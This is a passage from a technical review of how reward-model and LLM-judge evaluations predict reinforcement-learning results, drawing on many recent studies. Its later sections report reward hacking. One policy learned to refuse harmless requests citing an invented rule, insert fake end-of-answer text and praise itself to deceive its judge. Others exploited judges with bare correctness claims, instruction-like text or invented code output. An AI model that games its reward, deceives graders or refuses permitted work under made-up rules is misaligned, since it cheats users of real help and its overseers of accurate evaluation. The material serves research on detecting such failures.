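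The high overall correlation is unsurprising, because most of RewardBench 2 is itself a selection test with one good answer among four. The 113 reward models also vary widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank. The team trained some of them itself from a few base models, so the 113 are not independent cases.

The normal model of selection described earlier gives an exact link between accuracy and recovery. Suppose a judge compares two random answers to the same prompt and prefers the better one with probability a. Then:

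recovery = sin(π(a − 1/2))

Accuracies of 60, 70, and 80 percent correspond to recoveries of 31, 59, and 81 percent. Benchmark accuracies rarely fit this formula, because benchmark designers choose which answers to pair instead of drawing two at random from one policy.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link with judges of known quality. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold judge for testing the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. The team then optimized the same Llama model against each reward model, once with best-of-n selection and once with PPO. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold score from optimizing against the tested judge by the gain from optimizing against the gold judge itself.

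For selection, this share is the same as recovery. The share had a rank correlation (a correlation between two orderings) of 0.75 with accuracy on RewardBench.

Judges with similar accuracy could still behave very differently as n grew. Wen and colleagues take these differences as a sign that judges make several kinds of errors, because accuracy alone would determine how far true quality falls behind the judge's score if all errors were normally distributed and independent of quality. The gold score hardly declined at large n when the gold judge was the reward model trained on unaltered labels, but it declined noticeably for almost every judge under test when the gold judge was trained on data with 15 percent of labels reversed.

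### From accuracy to reinforcement learning

In the same experiment, accuracy had a weaker link to training results. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results of PPO, which Wen and colleagues ran without a KL penalty. How much weaker the link was depended on which model wrote the answers in the accuracy test.

| Source of the test answers | Rank correlation with selection results | Rank correlation with PPO results |
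|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's mix of models | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B, the policy itself | 0.64 | 0.65 |

When the test used the policy's own answers, a judge's accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n selection and of training about equally well, and no other source of answers predicted training results better. Wen and colleagues conclude that a test doesn't need answers from the policy, because using them didn't consistently improve on RewardBench's original answers. But the table is a mild reason to use them for someone who cares only about training.

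The quality of the test answers also affected how well the tests predicted results. Wen and colleagues sorted the answers to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Pairs of a middling answer and a poor one best predicted selection results, while pairs of a very good answer and a middling one worked better for PPO. They explain that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so the policy soon writes mostly high-scoring answers and the judge has to tell those apart.

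Training also lets one subject affect another, because training on any prompt changes weights that the policy uses for all prompts, whereas selection handles each prompt separately. For selection, judge accuracy on mathematics prompts was the best predictor of mathematics results, with a rank correlation of 0.61. For PPO, that correlation was only 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted mathematics results better, at 0.31.

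An accuracy test with a fixed budget can include more prompts or more answers per prompt. For the same total number of answers, Wen and colleagues generally got better predictions from more answers per prompt. The advantage was smaller when they measured the budget by the number of pairwise comparisons annotators would have to make. More answers per prompt then still helped to predict the results of best-of-n selection, but gave no clear advantage in predicting the results of PPO.

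Malik and colleagues also used PPO to train policies from Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. They averaged each trained policy's results over nine benchmarks, on which the starting policy averaged 54.1. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to produce weaker policies. But reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with similar averages, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

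This leveling off may come partly from how the team reported the results. For each reward model, they tried various training settings and used the best intermediate checkpoint. This hides any later decline in quality and gives a difficult reward model several chances to produce a good result.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores barely improved the policy. The largest losses occurred when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even closely related ones. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, yet reward models built on the Instruct version trained the Tulu policy poorly. A weaker KL penalty didn't remove the problem. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead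 of using the finished model.

### Two verifier studies with opposite conclusions

Recent studies of prompted language models as judges have reached different conclusions about how much accuracy matters. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, found a very close link between a verifier's accuracy and the policy trained with it. PRIME is a benchmark of 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. Experts marked whether each final answer was right and whether the reasoning led to it correctly.

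The second mark exists to catch lucky guesses. In one example, a solution calculates the area of a circle with radius 2 using the formula for circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π, which happens to be the right area. A verifier that checks only the final answer would accept this solution, and training would reward the wrong formula.

Wang and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, with PPO for 300 steps. A solution earned a reward only if its final answer matched the reference and the verifier accepted its reasoning. The team tested the trained policies on seven benchmarks with known answers, so the results didn't depend on another judge.

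| Verifier | Accuracy on PRIME | Lucky guesses caught | Trained 8B policy | Trained 14B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 45.9% | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 36.8% | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 29.4% | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 22.1% | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 4.7% | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based checker | 65.9% | – | 35.0 | 39.1 |
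| No training | – | – | 17.1 | 24.8 |

Among the five language models used as judges, accuracy on PRIME explains 94 percent of the variation in the 8B policy's results and 92 percent in the 14B policy's. Five data points are too few to establish such a close relationship, since the 95 percent interval for the correlation extends down to about 0.6 for the 8B policy and 0.5 for the 14B policy. These figures also exclude Math-Verify, which did worst on PRIME but produced a better 8B policy than two of the language models did. Including it reduces the explained variation to 59 percent for the 8B policy and 85 percent for the 14B policy.

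PRIME seems to predict training better because it tests how verifiers judge reasoning. It also measures how accurately each verifier judges the final answer alone, but among the same five language models, that accuracy explains only 55 percent of the variation for the 8B policy and 44 percent for the 14B policy.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions, and also trained the largest on legal and financial questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weighted verdicts.

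The team screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 for training. They compared each judge's verdicts with those of three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5). They measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when a judge credits criteria an answer doesn't meet or misses criteria it does meet. The frontier models also graded the trained policies.

Agreement with the frontier models identified the weakest judge but didn't put the others in the right order. On the full set of medical questions, GPT-OSS-20B had a higher F1 than Grok 4.20, but the 8B policy trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the one trained with Grok. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. The policy trained with Gemma was one of the best, but the policy trained with Qwen3 8B, which had started as a copy of its judge, ended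 up worse than before training.

These results also count against a general rule, suggested by the PPO runs with Tulu, that the judge and policy should come from the same model. Here a Gemma judge worked well for a Qwen policy and a Qwen judge didn't. The Tulu result may be specific to reward models, or to the way PPO uses them.

Plesner and colleagues emphasize the savings. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across all tests, policies trained with Gemma scored on average only one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge. But the team picked Gemma after seeing the training results. A rule based on agreement, which chose the cheapest judge with at least 80 percent accuracy, lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 points on the full set of medical questions. The team didn't train any policies with the frontier models, so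 the comparison doesn't show how much better those models' rewards would have been.

### Why the two studies disagree

PRIME tests a judge's single verdict on a whole solution, which is nearly the same decision that determines the reward in training. The rubric study's F1 measures agreement on separate criteria, whereas GRPO learns from differences between the weighted totals. Plesner and colleagues point out that a judge can do well on the separate criteria and badly on those differences, or the reverse.

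Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and all eight answers in a group miss the same one. A judge that wrongly credits all eight with it makes 8 errors in 40 verdicts, which is 80 percent accuracy. Every reward rises by the same amount, so the differences between answers stay the same and training isn't affected. Another judge makes only 2 errors, which is 95 percent accuracy, but both favor an answer that meets two criteria. That answer now gets a higher reward than one that meets three, so the policy learns to prefer a worse answer.

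Random variation probably also accounts for some of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues graded each policy on 140 medical questions or about 55 legal or financial ones, and they didn't repeat the training runs with different random seeds. Differences of one or two points between good judges may therefore be due to chance. In the PRIME experiment, the policies trained with the best language model scored 6 to 8 points higher over seven benchmarks than those trained with the worst.

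PRIME's choice of judges also makes close agreement between judge scores and policy results more likely. Its five language models include two sizes of Qwen3 and two of GPT-OSS, and in both families the larger model is the better verifier and reasoner. Many tests of general ability would rank these judges in roughly the same order. A pool of 12 judges from many developers is more likely to include some whose scores don't match their policy results.

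### Changing how the judge gives its verdict

If selection and training depend on the same qualities in a judge, a change that improves one should also improve the other. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several changes to a judge's procedure. They used GRPO to train two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on four test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each change.

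| Change to the judge's procedure | Effect on the judge's accuracy | Effect on the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Score each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Mostly higher for the small judge, lower for the large one | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Give the verdict before the explanation, not after it or without one | Highest of the three in 5 of 8 settings | Best of the three in 12 of 16 comparisons |
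| Judge all criteria in one call instead of separately | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 6 of 16 comparisons |

The 0-to-10 scale shows most clearly that a judge's accuracy and its usefulness in training can diverge. The scale lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B in all four settings but improved the trained policies in seven of eight comparisons, by about one point out of 100 on average. Accuracy with and without the scale isn't strictly comparable, because near misses on the scale earn partial credit. For example, a score of 7 counts as 90 percent right if the reference score is 8.

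Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to finer distinctions. The 0-to-10 scale reduced the share of tied rewards in every setting, so GRPO could learn from more groups of answers. But ties don't explain all the results. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct judged the larger policy, giving the verdict first increased the share of tied pairs from 38 to 46 percent on medical questions and from 26 to 34 percent on scientific ones, yet the trained policies still scored at least slightly higher on all four test sets.

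In these short runs with small models, a large increase in ties reduced performance only slightly. When the same small judge assessed all criteria in one call, the share of scientific questions on which all eight answers received the same reward rose from 3 to 34 percent, which removed about a third of the training signal. The larger policy then scored one to two points lower on the two scientific test sets.

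What a judge is asked to check can matter almost as much as which judge is used. Wang and colleagues trained each of their policies twice, once with GPT-OSS-120B checking only the final answer and once with it also checking the reasoning. Checking the reasoning raised the average result from 37.1 to 41.7 for the 8B policy and from 43.2 to 47.1 for the 14B policy. These gains are almost as large as those from replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. However, the 14B policy's score on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41 to 32 percent.

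Zhang and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection, with pools of up to 40 answers to 400 questions. The selected answers scored higher than a single answer in all 32 combinations of policy, judge, subject and n. The average gain rose from 7.8 points at n = 4 to 17.2 points at n = 40, and the averages showed no sign of overoptimization. This was a fairly easy test, because the judge saw the same rubric that the grader used. For one of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, the grader was also a larger model from the same family.

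However, the selection test used a separate scoring prompt, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100. It also used some different policies and judges. The study therefore can't show whether the changes that helped in training would also have helped in selection. Testing this would take little extra work, because the judges could rescore the same stored answers under each procedure.

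### From selection to training

Frick and colleagues' experiment allows the most direct comparison of selection with training. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, one per reward model. Each copy received an Arena score based on human votes, and a 38-point lead means winning about 55 percent of the time. The untrained model scored 1178.

The next table compares these scores with three tests of the reward models. The end score is the score at n = 32, averaged over five benchmarks and four policies. The AUC comes from the same answers. Agreement with votes is the share of Chatbot Arena answer pairs in which the reward model ranked the user's preferred answer higher. The last two rows give each test's correlation with the Arena scores.

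| Reward model | End score | AUC | Agreement with votes | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 64.2% | 0.682 | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 56.5% | 0.615 | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 55.3% | 0.602 | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 57.7% | 0.619 | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 56.6% | 0.599 | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 55.7% | 0.602 | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 52.9% | 0.547 | 56.6% | 1173 |
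| InternLM2 20B | 59.3% | 0.620 | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 57.6% | 0.605 | 59.3% | 1172 |
| **Correlation, all nine** | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.71 | |
| **Correlation without Athene 70B** | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 | |

Four of the nine reward models failed to improve the policy, and best-of-n selection didn't identify them. InternLM2 20B had the second-highest end score in selection, but the policy trained on it was no better than the untrained model. InternLM2 7B ranked eighth in selection but third in training.

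The end score correlates with training results only because of Athene 70B, which was best on every measure. Among the other eight reward models, selection results don't predict training results. Other summaries of the curve do slightly better, with correlations of 0.53 for the maximum and 0.59 for the average best-of-n results that Frick and colleagues list for each reward model. Using only the pools written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model most closely related to the trained policy, gives an end-score correlation of 0.42, so a better match between the pool and the policy didn't help here.

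Frick and colleagues also found that accuracy and AUC predicted the votes better than the curve summaries. They suggest that the summaries contain information about overoptimization, which may matter little for DPO with its fixed set of answers. They expect the summaries to be more useful for methods with a greater risk of overoptimization. This is plausible, but their experiment did not include such a method.

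Agreement with human votes was the best predictor, but it had an advantage over the other tests because both it and the outcome relied on votes from Chatbot Arena. A reward model that matched those users' preferences would do well on both. The selection test used problems with checkable answers, but users vote on more than correctness. A selection test in which people compared the selected answers might have predicted the votes better.

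The highest correlation that Frick and colleagues highlight in their conclusion is 0.77. With nine reward models, its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The end score's correlation of 0.45 has an interval from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the experiment can't establish that one test is better than the other. The team also compared 12 measures across 12 domains, and the highest of so many noisy correlations will usually exceed its true value.

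Skywork 27B agreed with fewer individual human votes than any other reward model in the table. But when Frick and colleagues used its verdicts to rank 20 language models, the result had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from human votes. Across the nine reward models, how well a reward model ranked language models had almost no correlation with training results. DPO learns from single answers, so errors that average out in a ranking of models can still affect training.

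Frick and colleagues split the human votes into categories such as programming, mathematics and hard prompts. When they gave more weight to the categories where each reward model was least accurate, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score rose to 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. Averaging the selection gain over several benchmarks could hide such a weakness, so each benchmark's curve is worth examining separately.

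The results from Malik and colleagues show that a selection test can miss a problem even when it uses the policy that will be trained. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated the answers for the selection test and was also the starting point for PPO. When the comparison included the mismatched reward models, selection results still tracked the benchmark scores, but PPO results did not. A developer relying on the selection test would probably have approved those reward models.

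Wen and colleagues report a more favorable result. With five answers per prompt, a best-of-5 measure and accuracy on the same answers each had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the results of PPO. But their ten reward models differed only in how many training labels the team had reversed. A reward model with fewer reversed labels is likely to be better in every respect, so almost any sensible test would put these judges in roughly the right order. Reward models from different developers also differ in their base models, training data and score scales, so a good result on one test is weaker evidence of good results on others.

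Estimating the correlation between selection and training results more precisely would require many more training runs. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study would need about 55 judges, each with its own trained policy, to get a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 0.75. Malik and colleagues could run selection with 113 reward models but PPO with only 17.

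## Reward hacking during training and whether earlier tests foresee it

Average results can hide reward hacking, in which a policy gets high rewards by exploiting the judge's errors. Several 2026 studies trained policies against language-model judges long enough to see this happen. Some also checked whether measurements taken before training could have predicted it.

### Judges that reason before scoring

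In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the gold-judge design of Gao and colleagues to prompted language models. Their gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models to act as judges by reproducing those scores. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score directly. Reasoning judges, mainly with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first wrote out their reasoning, having been trained to imitate the gold judge's.

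These judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps and without a KL penalty. By the end, nearly every policy scored close to 9 with the judge used to train it. With non-reasoning judges of every size, the gold judge's score rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither larger judges nor adding a KL penalty prevented it.

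With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers read about 100 answers from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge. It refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule against them, inserted text suggesting that the answer had ended, and then praised its own refusal. The gold judge still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 percent of the time.

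Agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict which of these outcomes occurred. The table shows this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score in long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises through deception |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
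| 8B, learned to reason without imitation | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises through deception |

A selection test would probably have missed the deception too. With a batch size of 1,024, a policy had written at least 700,000 answers by step 700, while a test with 500 prompts and 32 answers each has only 16,000. Even if a deceptive answer had appeared in a pool and won, the gold judge would have graded it as a success, so someone would have had to read it to notice the problem.

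### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to reduce the risk of relying on one grader. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which often credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the more reliable GPT-OSS-120B.

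To track hacking, the team looked at criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They measured the share of these that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

| Judge and subject | Wrong credits before training, share of all verdicts | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
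| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Here the measurement before training correctly identified the riskier judge. This was an easy case, because the team had deliberately chosen judges from opposite ends of the quality range.

The types of error also stayed similar throughout training. Both judges gave credit for criteria that an answer met only in part, claims that it only implied, and loosely related content. Training with the weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as training with the strong one, but the types occurred in similar proportions. Reading the judge's mistakes early in training would have revealed the kinds of error that later became more common. It would not have revealed the invented rules in the previous experiment,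 which emerged only after hundreds of steps.

A better judge did not fix flaws in the rubrics. On medical questions, when the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little penalized errors. In a selection test scored with the same rubrics, these longer answers would count as improvements.

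### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's many biases the policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding one bias at a time. A 27-billion-parameter judge scored each answer by its rubric, and answers with a chosen feature earned a bonus of 0.5. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The team tested each on an instruction-following task and a medical task, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

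The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers counted hacking as starting at the step when the feature had become common among high-scoring answers and the bonus had clearly raised the average reward. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A value above 1 means the feature was more common among good answers than bad ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
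|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, features with higher odds ratios led to earlier hacking. This may be because a feature of good answers also becomes more common through ordinary learning, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Six runs are weak evidence for a general rule, but anyone with a graded candidate pool can calculate the same ratio before training.

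The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings in instruction following or for the format in medical answers. The researchers suspect these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time. The bonus was the same size in all eight runs, so knowing about the bias would not have been enough to predict in which runs the policy would exploit it.

### Which flaw the policy exploits first

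Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the judge's weakness with the policy's behavior in a single measure. They call it exposure, and for a training step with 256 answers it is:

exposure = 256 × (policy's rate of producing a pattern) × (judge's false-positive rate on it)

The false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits in the first training step. If the policy produces 256 answers in that step, 2 percent of them follow a pattern, and the judge accepts half of those, exposure is 2.56.

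The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges compared its answers with the correct ones. The study covers 14 known types of pattern that can fool such judges, including meaningless text, bare claims that an answer is correct and text written as an instruction to the judge. The team measured false-positive rates by giving each judge a fixed example of each type on 471 problems.

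The policy produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of its 174,760 answers, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all 19. In three control runs where the patterns were not added, the policy exploited none of them within 300 steps.

The researchers therefore taught the policy to produce the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern was the same in every version, so they could test whether the policy's rate of producing the pattern also mattered.

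The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs, including controls, of 300 steps each. The team counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that followed it and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The AUC in the table, calculated from the 24 runs with the four main judges, is the chance that a measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one.

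| Measure before training | Named the first exploited pattern | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | – | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern that the policy exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest production rate, but it had the highest product of the two.

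Overall accuracy predicted reward hacking worse than chance, although the comparison is harsh because each judge has only one accuracy figure for all 14 patterns. Comparing two of the judges shows the problem more directly. One was 97.9 percent accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was only 93.3 percent accurate, but the policy exploited it in just one of three runs. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept some of the patterns.

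The 12 successes are less independent than they look, because all 12 runs started from one of three fine-tuned policies. The researchers therefore ran further tests and recorded their predictions in advance. In six runs, they taught the policy only two patterns, which together made up at most 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and one of exposure's two factors predicted the other. Exposure's prediction was correct in all six. In four more runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none.

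Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps this took, from about 140 at an exposure of 2 to about 70 at 4. It did not reliably predict what happened afterward. In six runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later took hold too, and in some of them it replaced the first.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

The team ran the four main judges on two sets of problems. The original policy solved 16.6 percent of the hard set and 76.1 percent of the easy set. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, the policy left some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 unexploited, while in one run on hard problems it exploited a pattern with an exposure of 1.92.

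This happens because GRPO compares answers within a group. An answer's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if it is one of six accepted. A successful exploit on a hard problem is often one of the few accepted answers in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

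On easy problems, a pattern can earn many rewards and still lose ground if the judge accepts ordinary answers more often. Lyu and colleagues account for this with a second score:

p × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

p is the policy's rate of producing the pattern, f is the judge's false-positive rate on it, and q is the share of all the policy's answers that the judge accepts. The score is negative if the judge accepts the pattern less often than an average answer. The score's AUC was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure.

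### What a selection test would have found

Lyu and colleagues did not run best-of-n selection. The figures in this part are new calculations from their data, not results of their study.

The unmodified policy produced one of the patterns about once in 9,200 answers. If the rate is the same for every prompt, the probability that a pool of n independent samples contains at least one such answer is about 1 − (1 − 1/9,200)^n.

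| Answers in the pool | Chance of at least one such answer |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.17% |
| 32 | 0.35% |
| 512 | 5.4% |
| 6,400 | 50% |

A best-of-16 test would almost never show the judge such an answer on any given prompt. Over 500 prompts, it would include about one such answer on average, too few to affect the selection curve.

For the fine-tuned policies, however, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation was 1.92, which means that 0.75 percent of all answers were exploits that the judge would accept. A test with 500 prompts and 16 answers each would contain about 60 of them, spread over 11 percent of the pools. So an ordinary selection test would have included many examples of every pattern that the policy first exploited within 300 steps.

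The selection curve could still have looked good. Suppose that 16.6 percent of answers are correct and the judge accepts all of them, along with the 0.75 percent that are exploits. If selection picks at random among the accepted answers, its accuracy approaches 96 percent in large pools. The judge would look excellent, although the remaining 4 percent are errors that training could amplify. To find these errors, the experimenter would have to read the wrong answers that the judge accepted.

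*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) also suggests that best-of-n selection often does not make rare reward hacking common. Its AI agents hacked the reward in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and did so no more often with selection than without it. A low rate under selection is therefore weak evidence that hacking will stay rare during long training, which can make a rare behavior common.

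### Flaws that small pools do reveal

Small pools of candidate answers can reveal a judge's errors when those errors are common from the start. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies judges that assess answers without seeing a correct one. During self-play training, such judges come to rate answers much more highly than their correctness justifies. Best-of-16 selection on programming problems produced the same inflation without training. Changing the wording of the instructions moved an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge from slightly too strict to far too lenient on the same 1,920 candidate programs.

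Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that 16 answers per task were enough to predict where training would reward wrong programs. The verifier was a set of unit tests for short programming tasks, and a larger set of tests measured true quality. Before training, Zhang measured how often a policy's programs passed the first set but failed the second. Across tasks, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of reward such programs later received in training.

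These errors did little harm. The policy's rate of rewarded errors stayed flat over 400 steps, and its accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 percentage points lower than after training with the larger test set. Many different wrong programs passed the tests, and the policy didn't learn to produce any particular kind more often. A pool can therefore show where a judge errs, but not whether the policy will learn to exploit the error.

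In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish harmless verifier errors from dangerous ones. They trained policies on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word or phrase. Rewarding "Certainly" limited the policy's improvement, but rewarding "python" made its accuracy collapse, because the policy learned to write code and invent its output instead of doing the calculation.

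Two measurements largely explained the outcomes: how common the phrase was at the start, and whether answers containing it were usually better or worse than average. Phrases that went with worse answers tended to cause collapse if they were common and usually disappeared if they were rare. The initial error rate was less informative. In another test, accepting wrong answers on only one side of the correct number created fewer errors at first but did more harm than accepting them on both sides. The researchers estimated a phrase's frequency and its link to answer quality from 16 answers to each of 576 questions, so a normal candidate pool is large enough to measure both for common phrases.

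### Using hard prompts and planted answers

Including hard prompts makes a selection test more sensitive to flaws. Suppose a pool of 16 answers contains one flawed answer that the judge accepts, and the judge otherwise accepts all the correct answers and no wrong ones. If selection picks at random among the accepted answers, it returns the flawed one about 36 percent of the time at the hard set's accuracy and 8 percent at the easy set's. Prompts with no correct answers are also useful, because any answer the judge accepts is an error. Benchmarks usually discard these prompts because no judge can choose well on them.

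To test a judge on rare patterns, the experimenter can plant answers that are known to be wrong and count how often the judge accepts them. This requires no human labels. Lyu and colleagues' audit required about 6,600 verdicts per judge. The results should be reported separately, because planted answers that are easy to reject would inflate recovery, as they did in Landesberg's data.

Calculating exposure requires both the false-positive rate from planted answers and the rate at which the policy itself produces the pattern. Lyu and colleagues measured the second rate with 16 answers to each of 250 problems, or 4,000 in total, and a selection test usually stores at least that many. If none of the 4,000 answers follows a pattern, that pattern's exposure is probably below 0.2. Extending the measured relation between exposure and timing to that value gives roughly 1,000 to 1,600 steps before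 exploitation. This is a long extrapolation from runs of 300 steps, but it suggests that not finding a pattern in the stored answers offers little reassurance about much longer runs.

Planted answers also test only for flaws that someone has thought of. Liu and colleagues saw attempts to manipulate judges in preliminary runs and added safeguards to the judge's instructions, but their policies learned to get around these safeguards. Results also depend on exact wording. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, a judge's false-positive rate for one example could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for the same type of pattern.

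Training the judge to reject known exploits helps, but other exploits still work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which this training cut the average number of falsely rewarded answers during GRPO from 655 to 42. A new search then found other exploits that the improved judges accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time.

### Testing again during training

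Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. Pools of answers from later checkpoints would also help with the second wave of exploitation that Lyu and colleagues observed, because training changes how often the policy produces each pattern.

When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with the weak judge, its score on a separate benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The panel's verdicts revealed the problem but required three frontier models at every checkpoint.

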